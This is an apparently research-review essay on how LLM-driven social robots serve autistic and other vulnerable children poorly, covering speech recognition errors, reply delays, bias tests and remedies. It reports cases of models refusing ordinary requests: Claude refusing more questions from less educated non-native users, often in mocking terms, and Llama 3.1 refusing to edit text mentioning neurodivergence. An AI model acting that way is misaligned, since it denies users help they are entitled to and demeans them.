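*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) describes a robot that used one of OpenAI's models for images and text to find members of staff and assign them tasks. The assignments became much fairer when the researchers replaced sensitive information about the staff with random values. The information must therefore have been influencing the decisions, so the problem persisted after text-davinci-003. But the study concerns office work and provides no evidence about autistic users in particular.

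Dogan and colleagues, who are designing robots to assess children's wellbeing, accept that newer models have stronger safeguards but argue that the underlying disparities persist. They cite research in which models gave less accurate and less truthful answers to people with limited English or less education, and still exaggerated stereotypes about social groups. It is therefore risky to assume that the bias has gone. The research doesn't show whether a current model would still choose a sad face for a blind teenager, and that answer could easily have changed.

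Repeating the studies would be fairly cheap, since none of them needs a robot or a participant. Some commercial models no longer provide the probabilities that Azeem and colleagues used, but researchers could ask for each decision many times and count the answers. They should run Höhn and colleagues' test on small models again, as well as on the best ones, because a school may keep a robot with a small model long after newer models have stopped making the same mistakes.

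## How much the language model contributes to a poor conversation

A robot can fail to respond to what a user says even if its language model is unbiased. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a storytelling robot that used a language model to write its replies and spent eight days in the homes of ten children aged four to six. After a story about an axolotl, a four-year-old asked the robot to wait and ran off to fetch her own toy axolotl. The robot kept asking what the axolotl in the story had done with her "gumption", a word it was supposed to teach. When the girl came back and held up the toy, the robot explained what gumption means.

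The girl had no diagnosis, so a stereotype about autism can't explain the reply. The robot had instructions to teach the word, and its software sent the model her speech but no picture of the toy. If the same thing had happened to Leah, an observer might well have blamed the model's bias.

One way to find the cause of a bad reply is to change one part of the robot and keep everything else the same. If correcting the transcript improves the reply, the cause was speech recognition, and if only a different language model improves it, the cause was the model. Sometimes two faults together produce a bad reply and fixing either one improves it, so the shares attributed to each part need not add up to 100%.

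### What the robot hears

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a correct one and count the words it replaced (S), left out (D) or inserted (I). They then divide the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose Leah says "I don't want the blue one" and the speech recognition software misses "don't". That is one error in six words, or 17%, and the robot offers her the blue one. If the software transcribes the sentence as "I don't want a blue thing", the error rate is 33%, but the meaning survives.

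In real tests too, a transcript with a lower error rate can be further from what the speaker meant. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) compared two transcripts of the question "how do you spell exercise". "How do you feel exercise" had an error rate of 20%, while "how to spell exercise", which is much closer in meaning, had 40%. For people who stutter, the rate also depends on whether the correct transcript includes their repetitions. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) found only one recent paper from the main speech conferences that tested both with and without them.

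Despite these limits, the gaps between groups are large enough to matter. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on interviews from autism assessments. *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests it on pupils talking to a virtual science tutor, and *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) reports Whisper's errors by school grade. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tests eight commercial systems on people with dysarthria, unclear speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles.

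| Speakers | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People with typical speech | under 5% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Adults in autism assessments | 8.4% | Xu and colleagues |
| Children in the same assessments | 35.0% | Xu and colleagues |
| Those with low autism severity scores | about 33% | Xu and colleagues |
| Those with high autism severity scores | 39% to 42% | Xu and colleagues |
| Pupils talking to a science tutor | 14.8% | Feng and colleagues |
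| Kindergarten children | 84.6% | *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* |
| Fifth-grade children | 18.7% | *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* |
| People with mild dysarthria, leading systems | 1% to 2% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| People with severe dysarthria, every system | over 51% | Alsayegh and Masood |

The rows come from different recordings, so only those from the same source are safe to compare. In the autism assessments, the gap between children and adults was about 27 percentage points, while the gap between children with high and low severity scores was 6 to 9. Being a child therefore seems to matter more than being autistic. But most of the children in this test had no autism diagnosis, and only 42 recordings came from children with high scores. The assessment is also meant for children who speak fluently, so the figures probably understate the problem for those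 who don't.

These results also come from a model that the researchers had trained further on similar interviews. An off-the-shelf system built on Whisper had an average error rate of 86% on the same recordings. Xu and colleagues' error rates for children and adults are slightly stricter than ordinary word error rates because they also count words that the software assigned to the wrong speaker.

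More than half of Whisper's errors with kindergarten children were inserted words. These may be worse than missed words, because the language model then replies to something nobody said. The same table gives 22% to 30% for grades 6 to 10, which are closer to Ben's age. It also lists no missed words in those grades for three different models, so the recordings or the scoring probably differed.

Dysarthria is common among children with cerebral palsy, and according to *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026), it can reduce speech recognition accuracy to 50–60%. The table's figures for severe dysarthria come from four speakers.

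Speech recognition for children is improving quickly. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* reports that the best teams in a 2026 competition cut the error rate of the leading children's model by more than half. Some of the figures above may soon be out of date, though robots that schools have already bought may not get the new software.

A word error rate also understates how often a conversation goes wrong. The children who used the storytelling robot said between 2.5 and 6.3 words per turn on average. If a child says three words and the software has a 35% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others, 73% of her turns will contain an error. At the adults' rate of 8.4%, 23% would. Real errors cluster, so the true shares are probably lower. But a short turn gives the language model less context for guessing what the child meant.

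Antony and colleagues observed that speech recognition errors led the robot to imply that correct answers were wrong, and to say goodbye to children who had asked for another story. This happened to a four-year-old boy with a speech delay, who was the only child to say he disliked the robot. He explained that "she doesn't want to talk to me". A transcription error contributed to this impression, but a biased language model could have given him the same one.

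### Repairing a bad transcript, or making it worse

A language model can sometimes partly make up for speech recognition errors. In a guessing game described in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025), preschool children with language difficulties guessed words from a robot's clues. For the clue "an animal that lives in foreign countries", speech recognition transcribed one child's unclear but apparently correct answer as "dig". The robot replied "Almost correct!", which didn't confirm the child's answer, but an older robot would probably have rejected it outright.

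Models that take in sound directly also misrecognize speech. In Alsayegh and Masood's tests, they did no better than conventional speech recognition for speakers with severe dysarthria. With its default settings, GPT-4o had an error rate of 60% for these speakers, partly because it sometimes switched to another language. Feng and colleagues describe a pupil who explained that an electromagnet would be impossible without electricity. One audio model replaced the explanation with "The electromagnet is not working." Because that sentence is fluent and plausible, it would give a later component no sign of the error.

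These gaps are a form of thin coverage, since Xu and colleagues suspect that Whisper was trained mainly on adults' speech. The coverage is thin in the recordings, not in online text about autism, so removing every cliché from the language model would not make Whisper any better at transcribing the boy with the speech delay.

### Unusual wording

Even with a perfect transcript, a model may have trouble with some ways of talking. Many autistic children use echolalia, repeating phrases they have just heard or remember from elsewhere. If a robot asks "Do you want another story?" and a child answers "another story", she may mean yes, or she may be repeating the sounds while she thinks, and a parent can often tell which.

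Researchers have started to include echolalia in language-model systems, but mainly as a symptom. *A Proactive Multi-Agent Dialogue Framework for Assessing Social Language Disorder Traits* (2026) treats it as one of ten traits for its system to detect. In *From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance* (2026), a model plays an autistic child, and one of its prompts makes it mechanically repeat the doctor's last phrase. Neither approach tests whether a model can respond well to a real child's echo. Simulated echoes could do harm as training data, because a robot might learn from them that children's echoes carry no message.

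There is little direct evidence on very short turns either. Two of the ten children who talked with the storytelling robot had an autism diagnosis, and they averaged 2.5 and 5.0 words per turn. A four-year-old without a diagnosis also averaged 2.5, so short turns at this age aren't limited to autistic children. Antony and colleagues did not report whether shorter turns got worse replies.

Limited English has received more attention. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a language model to translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then had 34 models answer a sample of 5,000. The researchers rated each request from 1 to 4 on several aspects of fluency, such as vocabulary and spelling. A one-point improvement in one aspect was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Making a model ten times larger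 raised the score by about 0.21 points.

Each aspect of fluency seems to have a small effect, but if the effects add up, a request with the top score on all four reported aspects would get an answer roughly one point better than one with the bottom score on all four. Part of this difference would not be bias, because one aspect is how fully the writer develops an idea, and any listener would struggle with a vague request. Zhou and colleagues tested only the first reply and removed many short requests, so their results provide little evidence about conversations with a child who answers in two words.

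A model can also respond differently when told that a user speaks limited English. At MIT, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions. They varied the user's education, English and country of origin but kept the questions the same. The method is much like a paired-prompt test, and because every question has a correct answer, a drop in accuracy can't be dismissed as a matter of taste.

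GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did significantly worse on questions about common misconceptions when the user had little education or was not a native speaker. The drop was largest for users to whom both applied. On science questions, GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant.

Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. In one refusal, it called a question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". If the 44% figure also held for less educated non-native speakers, roughly one in twenty of their questions got an insulting refusal.

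Poole-Dayan and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that a description of the user can make a model's answers worse and not just different. However, the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, they concede that their user biographies were caricatures, and none of the biographies concerned autism or mental illness. Still, a robot that stores a carer's notes about a child in its prompt would be giving the model a quite similar description.

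Autistic people's wording could sometimes help them too. The list of ten traits includes unusually formal speech that sounds like written text. A teenager who speaks this way would produce the kind of prompt that got better answers in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

### Delays, interruptions and staring

In the first workshops, the storytelling robot took about ten seconds to reply. Children talked over it, lost interest or answered their parents instead. Antony and colleagues rebuilt the system to respond faster, but the final version still sometimes replied too late and sometimes interrupted. One girl was describing a roller coaster where everyone was screaming "because it was so fun and" when the robot interrupted to tell her that she loved big adventures.

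Adults dislike delays as well. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with virtual characters that replied after one of three delays. About 57% preferred the character that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 61% disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds, compared with 33% expected by chance. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites older work suggesting that a pause of about four seconds can break a speaker's train of thought, while shorter pauses can feel natural.

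The language model causes part of the delay before a robot replies. The robot in *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025) took 1.35 seconds on average to turn a transcript into a reply, and the language model accounted for 0.76 seconds of this, or 56%. The longest delay was 4.88 seconds. These figures exclude the time the robot needs to recognise speech and decide that the user has finished speaking.

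That decision creates a conflict between users. The storytelling robot normally ended a child's turn after 1.5 seconds of silence, and sooner if the sentence seemed complete. Leah might pause for two seconds in the middle of a sentence and lose her turn. If the designer raises the limit to three seconds, she can finish, but every other child waits longer. Adding the 1.35 seconds from the other robot brings the total to about 4.4 seconds, long enough that people may lose track of the conversation. A single setting would therefore serve some children worse than others even if the language model treated them all alike.

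A robot's gaze can also cause discomfort, especially for autistic people. Face-tracking software may keep the robot's eyes on the user throughout a conversation, and the language model is usually not involved.

### Nine adults and a talking head

Markelius's study of nine adults, mentioned earlier, is a rare account of how these faults feel in live conversation. The participants, aged 18 to 40, each had three sessions in Gothenburg with Furhat, a robot head and torso that projects an animated face onto a mask. GPT-3.5 generated the robot's replies. Participants designed its face, voice and personality before talking to it, and the conversations had no fixed topic.

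Six of the nine participants reported some emotional disruption, ranging from sadness to frustration and a sense of betrayal. One nearly cried because the conversation felt so empty. Five complained about turn-taking or long-winded replies, and one of them said that being talked over reminded her of the familiar experience of being interrupted as a woman. An autistic participant was uncomfortable with the robot's constant eye contact.

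Several of these complaints could have more than one cause:

| Complaint | What the language model contributed | What else may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| It was condescending about mental health | It wrote the words | The personality that the participant had designed |
| It mentioned other friends but wouldn't say more about them | It wrote the words | An invented backstory in the prompt |
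| Its replies were too long | It wrote too much | A prompt that didn't keep replies short |
| It didn't let people finish | Long replies left less room to speak | Software that misjudged the end of a turn |
| It stared | Probably nothing | Programmed gaze |

The design tool had a slider that ran from "more confrontational" to "more friendly". A participant who moved it towards "more confrontational" might have received a harsh reply from any model that followed the setting. Each participant also talked to a different robot, because each had designed their own.

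The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate these causes. The same participants might have felt just as sad after talking to GPT-3.5 on a screen, or after discussing the same subjects with a stranger. They also knew the research was about ethical problems, so they may have looked for some. Even if the nine participants had been a random sample, six out of nine would be consistent with a true rate from about 30% to just over 90%.

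Markelius studied fewer people in more depth and does not claim that the results apply to everyone. The study is good evidence that such reactions occur, and the complaint about eye contact is especially useful because a survey about the robot's words would have missed it. Researchers could follow it up without changing the language model, by letting autistic users talk to the same robot with and without steady eye contact.

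### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how much of a poor conversation is due to the model's bias. Measuring this would require an experiment with two groups of users and two models, with everything else fixed.

An experiment could compare how two versions of one model converse with autistic and non-autistic children of the same age. The second version would have further training to remove clichés about autism. Comparing products from two companies would be less useful, because they differ in many other ways. The prompt would describe each child as a designer normally would, including any diagnosis. A hidden typist would correct the transcripts of the children's speech, and the software would hold back every reply until two seconds after the child had finished. The robot's voice, gaze and activities would stay the same. Afterwards, the children would rate the conversation,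 and judges who didn't know which model was running would assess whether the robot responded to what each child said.

Here are some invented average ratings out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points:

| | Model with clichés | Model without them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic children | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Non-autistic children | 6.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 |

The second model helps both groups, so some of the improvement has nothing to do with autism. Autistic children gain 1.2 points and the other group gains 0.6, so the interaction is 0.6 points, or 0.3 standard deviations. The gap between the groups shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9, so in this example the clichés account for 40% of the original gap. The rest must have other causes, such as the activities or the children's expectations.

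Unfortunately, interactions are hard to detect. Let n be the number of children in each of the four cells and σ the standard deviation of their ratings. Each cell's average has a variance of σ²/n. The interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is 2σ/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. An interaction of 0.3 standard deviations therefore requires

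n = 4 × 2.8² / 0.3² ≈ 350

children per cell, or 1,400 in total, half of them autistic.

A crossover study, in which each person tries both versions in random order, needs far fewer people because it compares each person with themselves. Suppose researchers ask only whether disclosure makes conversations worse for autistic users. Each user talks to the robot twice, once with the diagnosis in the prompt and once without. If the correlation between a person's two ratings is r, the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)). At r = 0.5, this is σ, and detecting an effect of 0.3σ requires 2.8² / 0.3², or about 88 people.

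The larger experiment could use the same trick by letting every child talk with both models.

| Design | What it tests | People needed for an effect of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, each child meets one model | Whether the second model helps autistic children more | About 1,400 |
| Two groups, each child meets both models | The same | About 350 |
| Autistic users only, with and without disclosure | Whether disclosure changes the quality of the conversation | About 88 |

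The last two figures assume a correlation of 0.5. If it were 0.2, the disclosure study would need about 140 people. Children may also rate the second session lower because the novelty has worn off, which adds noise even when the order is random. Detecting an effect twice as large would take only a quarter as many people.

Studies of social robots are usually much smaller. The 66 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled had an average of 53 participants, ten children used the storytelling robot, and the trial of therapy exercises for university students had 38 participants. With 53 people across the four cells, researchers would detect a true interaction of 0.3 standard deviations less than 10% of the time. Any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 1.1 standard deviations, more than three times the true effect. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak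 evidence that the model is fair, and a large difference in a small study is probably an overestimate.

Several laboratories could together recruit 350 children by sharing a robot and a protocol. Recruiting 88 teenagers with depression for the disclosure study would be harder, because researchers would first have to persuade an ethics committee that neither version was likely to hurt the participants.

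Meanwhile, researchers could look for the causes of bad replies in conversations they have already recorded. For a sample of these replies, they could correct the transcript by hand and have the same model answer again. If the new reply is still bad, they could remove the diagnosis from the prompt, then change the designer's instructions, and finally try another model, checking the reply after each change. They should vary the order of these changes, because when two faults overlap, all the improvement is attributed to whichever is fixed first. Researchers can only use this method to assess one turn at a time, since a better reply would have changed what the child said next. They also need the audio, the transcript and the full prompt. The storytelling robot already saved the audio and transcript.

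## What reduces the harm

Designers can try to reduce a robot's stereotyped replies by changing what the language model receives, changing the model itself, or checking its replies before the robot speaks them. They can also change how they design and test the robot. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these remedies, but mostly on written text, and almost every remedy has a drawback for the user.

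### Hiding the diagnosis

A model can't stereotype a child based on a diagnosis it never receives, so a designer who planned to put the diagnosis in the system prompt can leave it out. Replacing sensitive information with random values, as in the office robot study, works in much the same way.

Users who disclose a diagnosis aloud are harder to protect, because software has to find the disclosure in the transcript and remove it before the model replies. Höhn and colleagues tried using the four small models they were testing for bias to do this, and compared the results with descriptions edited by hand. None of the models edited as precisely as people did. Llama 3.1 performed worst, mainly because its safety tuning sometimes made it refuse to produce any output when a description mentioned neurodivergence.

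The hand-edited descriptions were the standard for this comparison, so the models could not have outperformed the people. Larger current models would probably do better at such simple editing. A list of banned words would not be enough. Of the 304 disclosures that Höhn and colleagues collected, 51 named no condition, as in "I was diagnosed when I was 4", so software that searched only for words like "autism" and "ADHD" would miss about one in six. It would also leave in mentions of a special school or a therapist, from which a model could guess the condition.

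Removing users' disclosures has drawbacks even when it is done perfectly. Suppose Leah asks, "I'm autistic. Do other autistic kids hate discos?" Without the disclosure, the model receives "Do other kids hate discos?" and answers a different question. She may also have wanted the robot to know she is autistic, and it would respond as if she hadn't said so. Höhn and colleagues accept that ignoring disclosures could even out the quality of the text, but they don't consider this true recipient design. For that, a robot would need to identify which facts about a user matter at the moment, which they expect to be difficult in open conversation.

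A designer can often avoid the problem by replacing the diagnosis with the information it was meant to convey. "Ten-year-old with autism" could become "prefers literal language, loves animals, needs longer to answer". The last item doesn't have to reach the language model, because the software that decides when a turn has ended can use it directly. Several of the autistic adults in the advice study by Wohn and colleagues preferred to describe themselves this way. This takes more work because someone has to ask Leah or her parents. A list of traits can also still suggest the diagnosis.

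Someone should keep a record of each child's diagnosis outside the prompt, with the family's consent. Without that record, nobody can check whether the robot serves autistic children worse than their classmates.

### Telling the model not to stereotype

Instructions are the easiest way to change a model's behaviour when it has been given the user's diagnosis. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, which also found that a stated profile hardly reduces advice to mask, tested versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its full instructions told the model to organise its answer clearly, break tasks into small steps, avoid recommending that the user imitate non-autistic behaviour, and briefly acknowledge the user's situation before giving advice. Two other language models scored how strongly each answer encouraged masking, from 0 to 4.

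| What the model received | Claude, average score | GPT, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| The question and a neurodivergent profile | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| The question, the profile and the instructions | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The study tested all four instructions together, so it can't separate their effects. Presumably the ban on recommending imitation accounted for most of the effect. If so, the result mainly shows that models usually obey a direct ban on one kind of advice, and a designer would have to anticipate each stereotype and write a ban for it.

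The study can't establish whether the instructions reduced stereotyping in general, because its two language-model judges agreed about stereotyping no better than chance. Their agreement score was −0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed well about masking, with a score of about 0.8. A designer therefore can't rely on a pair of language models alone to judge whether an instruction has worked.

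As a side effect, the instructions also made answers about 22% longer and added headings, which are useless in speech. Long replies were already a common complaint among the adults who talked with the robot head Furhat. Once the model had the profile, words such as "maybe" and "might" fell from about two per answer to fewer than 0.5, with or without the instructions. A child may take advice more seriously when it sounds more certain.

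A flat ban on masking advice can also override a choice that is the user's to make. The largest reductions came on questions that asked how to suppress a neurodivergent trait. A teenager who wants to sit still through one job interview might reasonably want an answer, along with a warning about the strain of doing it every day.

Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, measured a larger improvement on a narrower task. They asked 15 models to describe 200 artificial photographs of people, first without mentioning disability and then with a suggestion that the person might have one of nine types of disability. With that suggestion, models often described things the picture didn't show. In the paper's illustration, a description treats a tidy office as a sign that the person at the desk is struggling inside. When the models were told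 not to make such guesses, the share of descriptions containing them fell from 44% to 6%, an average calculated from the published figures for the 15 models. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model of the kind that could run on a robot, the share fell from 94% to 32%.

The main side effect was in GPT-4o mini, which withheld a proper description 22% of the time without the instruction and 41% with it. However, its published scores with the instruction are almost identical to the larger GPT-4o's on every measure, so someone may have mixed up the two models.

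This task is relevant to a robot whose camera software describes the child to the language model. But it is easier than conversation in one respect, because the model should nearly always ignore the suggested disability. The result is good evidence that an instruction can make a model disregard a label, but it doesn't show that an instruction can make a model use one sensibly, as Leah needs it to when she asks about autistic children and discos.

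Research on other groups is less encouraging. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried several ways of reducing bias through the prompt, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. A model's bias before prompting largely predicted its bias afterwards, with correlations of at least 0.94 for gender on one task and 0.98 for age on another. Designers therefore can't assume that an instruction that worked in a published test will work in their robot. In AccessEval, the test of everyday questions described earlier, Panda and colleagues got better answers with a preliminary version of disability-aware prompting. Larger and commercial models were not consistently less biased, so switching to one isn't a dependable alternative.

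### Retraining the model

A designer can also train the model further instead of adding an instruction to every prompt. Höhn and colleagues suggest using their paired descriptions to teach a model to answer the description that discloses autism as it would answer the one that does not. They have not tested this approach, and it has the same weakness as hiding the diagnosis, because the model would learn to ignore autism even when the user wants it taken into account.

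Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. For Leah's question about a present, the better reply might suggest a book about axolotls, and the worse one might warn her that parties are loud. A common method, direct preference optimisation, works with the quantity

m = ln(p(better) / p₀(better)) − ln(p(worse) / p₀(worse))

where p is the probability that the model now gives to a reply and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. At the start, m is 0. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, m rises to about 1.39. The algorithm keeps adjusting the model's weights to increase m, pushing less hard as m grows.

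However, m can also rise when both replies become less likely. If the better reply's probability halves and the worse one's falls to a tenth, m is about 1.61, which counts as greater success. This matters when the two replies share most of their words, because making the worse reply less likely can also reduce the probability of phrases that the better one needs.

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, observed damage of this kind, such as repetition, while training models for therapy with Chinese autistic children. They wanted the models to stop agreeing with a child's factual mistakes and to stop following the child off topic. They made pairs of replies that differed in as few words as possible, then changed the calculation for the worse reply so that the differing words counted more and the shared words less.

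An autism therapist judged how often each model avoided both faults in 182 test dialogues:

| Stage of training | Llama 3 Chinese 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| After learning from therapy dialogues | 60% | 65% | 57% |
| After ordinary preference training as well | 80% | 81% | 88% |
| After the weighted version instead | 89% | 91% | 93% |

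These are large improvements from only 912 training pairs. A language model wrote the children's remarks in the tests, and there was only one human judge, although two language models gave similar scores. The study shows that a small team can substantially change how a model talks to autistic children, but reducing stereotyping was not one of its aims.

The second fault should worry critics of robots built to correct autistic children. Suppose Leah interrupts an exercise about the weather to ask what gift to get someone who loves axolotls. Under this test, a robot fails if it takes up her question and passes if it steers her back to the weather. A therapist may be right to want this for a child who changes the subject to escape every difficult question, but for Leah the higher score would mean a worse conversation. The training method can teach either behavior equally well, so the result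 depends on who decides which reply is better.

Rizvi and colleagues make a broader version of this objection. They argue that preference training averages many people's judgements and so teaches models the majority's idea of acceptable language. In their view, this has reduced open slurs but marginalised neurodivergent ways of talking. This is plausible, but their rewriting test did not establish it.

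Panda and colleagues also tried preference training on two small models in the image study. They trained the models to prefer the plain description of a picture whenever a judge found fault with the description that mentioned disability. This reduced unsupported guesses more than the instruction did. It also removed stereotypes completely, although these had appeared in only 0.2% and 1.3% of the two models' descriptions in the main test.

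### Checking replies before the robot speaks

A filter is a program that checks each reply and blocks the bad ones. Its main drawback is that it also blocks some good replies. If 20 of every 1,000 replies contain a stereotype, a filter that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would block 16 stereotyped replies and 49 harmless ones. About three-quarters of the times that the robot changed the subject or fell back on a stock phrase, the blocked reply would have been harmless.

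Harmful text is harder to filter when the harm depends on context. Rizvi gives an example of a sentence that looks harmless until the surrounding text reveals an allusion to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. A filter that checks one reply at a time also can't detect stereotyping that shows up only across many replies. If Leah asks whether to watch an old favourite or a new film, "Watch your favourite!" is a good answer, and it becomes a problem only if autistic children get it twice as often as others.

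In *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2026) consider current safeguards of this kind insufficient for robots in everyday use and add that safeguards built on human feedback encode the biases of the people who gave it. The earlier tests of toxicity scores and ableism detection showed that a filter could block a teenager's mention of his mental illness but allow a sentence that calls autism a deficit.

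A stricter approach limits the robot to stories, pictures and phrases that people have reviewed. Dogan and colleagues recommend this for robots that assess children's wellbeing. It prevents unexpected wording, but if a language model still chooses which item to use, its choices can be biased even when every item is fine. For example, a bank might contain 30 stories about adventures and 10 about quiet afternoons at home, and a model that knows the diagnosis might keep picking the quiet ones for autistic children. Designers would need to compare the model's choices across children as well as review the items.

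Reviewers also can't foresee everything that might upset a particular child. Participants in Dogan and colleagues' study advised against military and police themes for children who had fled war. But one recalled a girl who could be upset by a picture of grass because a snake had bitten her in a forest. Another participant thought a routine for responding to distress would be more useful than trying to predict every cause.

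### A therapist who approves the content

The most cautious option is to have a person approve what the model writes before the robot says it. Mishra and colleagues designed their perspective-taking robot, a NAO, to work this way. The language models write a short social situation, a question about it and three possible answers. A therapist reviews them on a computer, and NAO reads out the situation and the question only if the therapist decides they suit the child. The therapist then records whether the child answered correctly, and NAO either praises the child or repeats the question with the three options.

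A psychologist, a neurophysician and two specialists in special education each ran a session. These four experts rated performance at 5.25 out of 7 with the robot and 4.00 in an ordinary session without one, and reported no significant increase in effort, frustration or mental demand. They rated their preference for using the system in therapy or education at an average of 4.00 out of 5.

Mishra and colleagues also report that the experts found the robot ideally safe and likeable, but this means only that the ratings did not differ significantly from a perfect 5. With four people, that test is very easy to pass, and even ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 3 would do so. The robot did score significantly below perfect for generating content, which was the language models' contribution. Mishra and colleagues attribute the experts' limited enthusiasm about using the system in therapy partly to its training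 material, 38,000 everyday social situations that were not compiled with autistic children in mind.

The study doesn't report how often the experts rejected an item, which would have been the most useful number. Their approval might be an unnecessary burden if they rejected one item in a hundred, but nobody should run the robot without it if they rejected one in three.

Therapist approval suits exercises because the therapist can read the next item before the robot needs it. In free conversation, the child has to wait while the therapist reads each reply. A therapist who reads four words a second needs five seconds to read a 20-word reply, and then has to decide whether to approve it. With the robot's own processing time added, the reading time alone comes close to the longest delay in the earlier test with adults, which most of them disliked. Approval also brings back the cost of having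 a trained person in every session.

A therapist may also approve replies that critics object to. In the study of autistic workers, the counsellor disagreed with most of the participants about which advice was good. A therapist who believes in training eye contact will see nothing wrong when the robot asks for it. A therapist's approval protects children from unexpected replies, but it can't correct an assumption that the therapist shares with the model.

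### Asking the people concerned

Unlike these checks, co-design can change what the robot is for. Future users help choose its purpose before anyone writes a prompt, as teenagers did for EMAR.

Dogan and colleagues consulted adults who know children with communication difficulties about a robot that would help assess the wellbeing of children aged 8 to 11. Two parents and five professionals joined two focus groups about developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with understanding or using spoken language that affects about one in 14 children at school entry. Another seven professionals, in two groups, discussed children who had been forced to migrate.

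Besides reviewed content, the researchers make four recommendations:

- People should interpret sensitive results and respond when a child discloses abuse or distress.
- Teams should design the robot with the communities concerned and validate it on them.
- They should test language models for bias before and during use, including against combinations such as disability and nationality.
- The robot's appearance should avoid racial or military associations, and it should not act as an authority over the child.

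These recommendations are sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves a conversation. They draw on published research about AI bias as well as on the focus groups. No children took part, and the study did not cover autism. Its participants still raised points that a text-only test would miss. One parent thought her son would open up if the robot made a couple of movements and then waited for him to take the initiative, because people had told him what to do all his life. Another participant compared the robot's look to a *Star Wars* stormtrooper's.

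Users can also help label the data that trains models and filters. Rizvi had people who had been labelling sentences as anti-autistic or not relabel some of them as a group, and they simplified the labelling scheme. In a preliminary study, the same person's labels sometimes changed from one occasion to the next. If careful people find this task so hard, designers have reason to doubt any filter that is presented as settling which sentences are anti-autistic.

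Co-design has limits too. Most of the adults who designed their own Furhat still found some conversations with it upsetting, because choosing a robot's personality doesn't determine what the model will say. To include children who hardly speak, designers would also need a method other than workshops, such as observing when a child turns away.

### Reporting and certification

Matuszek and colleagues want researchers to be open about how they use language models in robots. Their guidelines came from a 2024 workshop with more than 30 participants. At a minimum, a paper should state which model and version the robot used, why the team chose it, how they evaluated it, whether it is a stopgap or a proposed product, what it does in the robot, and what the ethical implications are.

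This list omits the prompt, which outsiders need to tell the designer's assumptions from the model's. The longer guidance for researchers does recommend reporting the exact prompts and the dates on which the team used the model. Readers can then object to a phrase like "deficits in social communication" in a published prompt and, if they know the version, rerun the test when a new model comes out.

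The guidelines also cover engineers, users, regulators and the people who decide whether to buy a robot, such as parents and school administrators. Matuszek and colleagues suggest plain information sheets that describe how the robot can fail, since a head teacher won't read a technical paper. They warn that companies can use long documents to escape responsibility. They leave the special needs of children and disabled people to future work, which is a notable gap because one of them, Kennington, led the 2024 report that singled out autistic children and teenagers with mental illness.

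Disclosure puts most of the burden on the reader, and certification would shift it to the maker. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, who tested models by having them choose a robot's facial expressions and chores, have called for independent safety certification like that in aviation and medicine. Matuszek and colleagues discuss a related idea from their workshop, licensing the people who build such robots, but note that this would be hardest on small companies.

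Certifying a robot would require a measurable standard and, for rare harms, a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a robot gives a harmful reply in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 conversations with no harmful replies. The result would apply only to the model, prompt and kind of user tested. If the company updated the model, testers would have to start again or argue that the change didn't matter. Most of the conversations would also have to be simulated, because testers shouldn't expose thousands of children to an untested robot.

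### When remedies conflict

The sharpest conflict is between fixed content and adaptability. A robot that uses only reviewed phrases will never tell Leah something its reviewers would have refused, but those phrases almost certainly include nothing about axolotl people. She would get the same stock line about birthday cake that an older robot would have given her. The participants Dogan and colleagues consulted worried about bias and upsetting material, but they also wanted the robot to follow each child's interests and let the child lead. One professional said that the best icebreaker is "whatever is organic between me and the young person".

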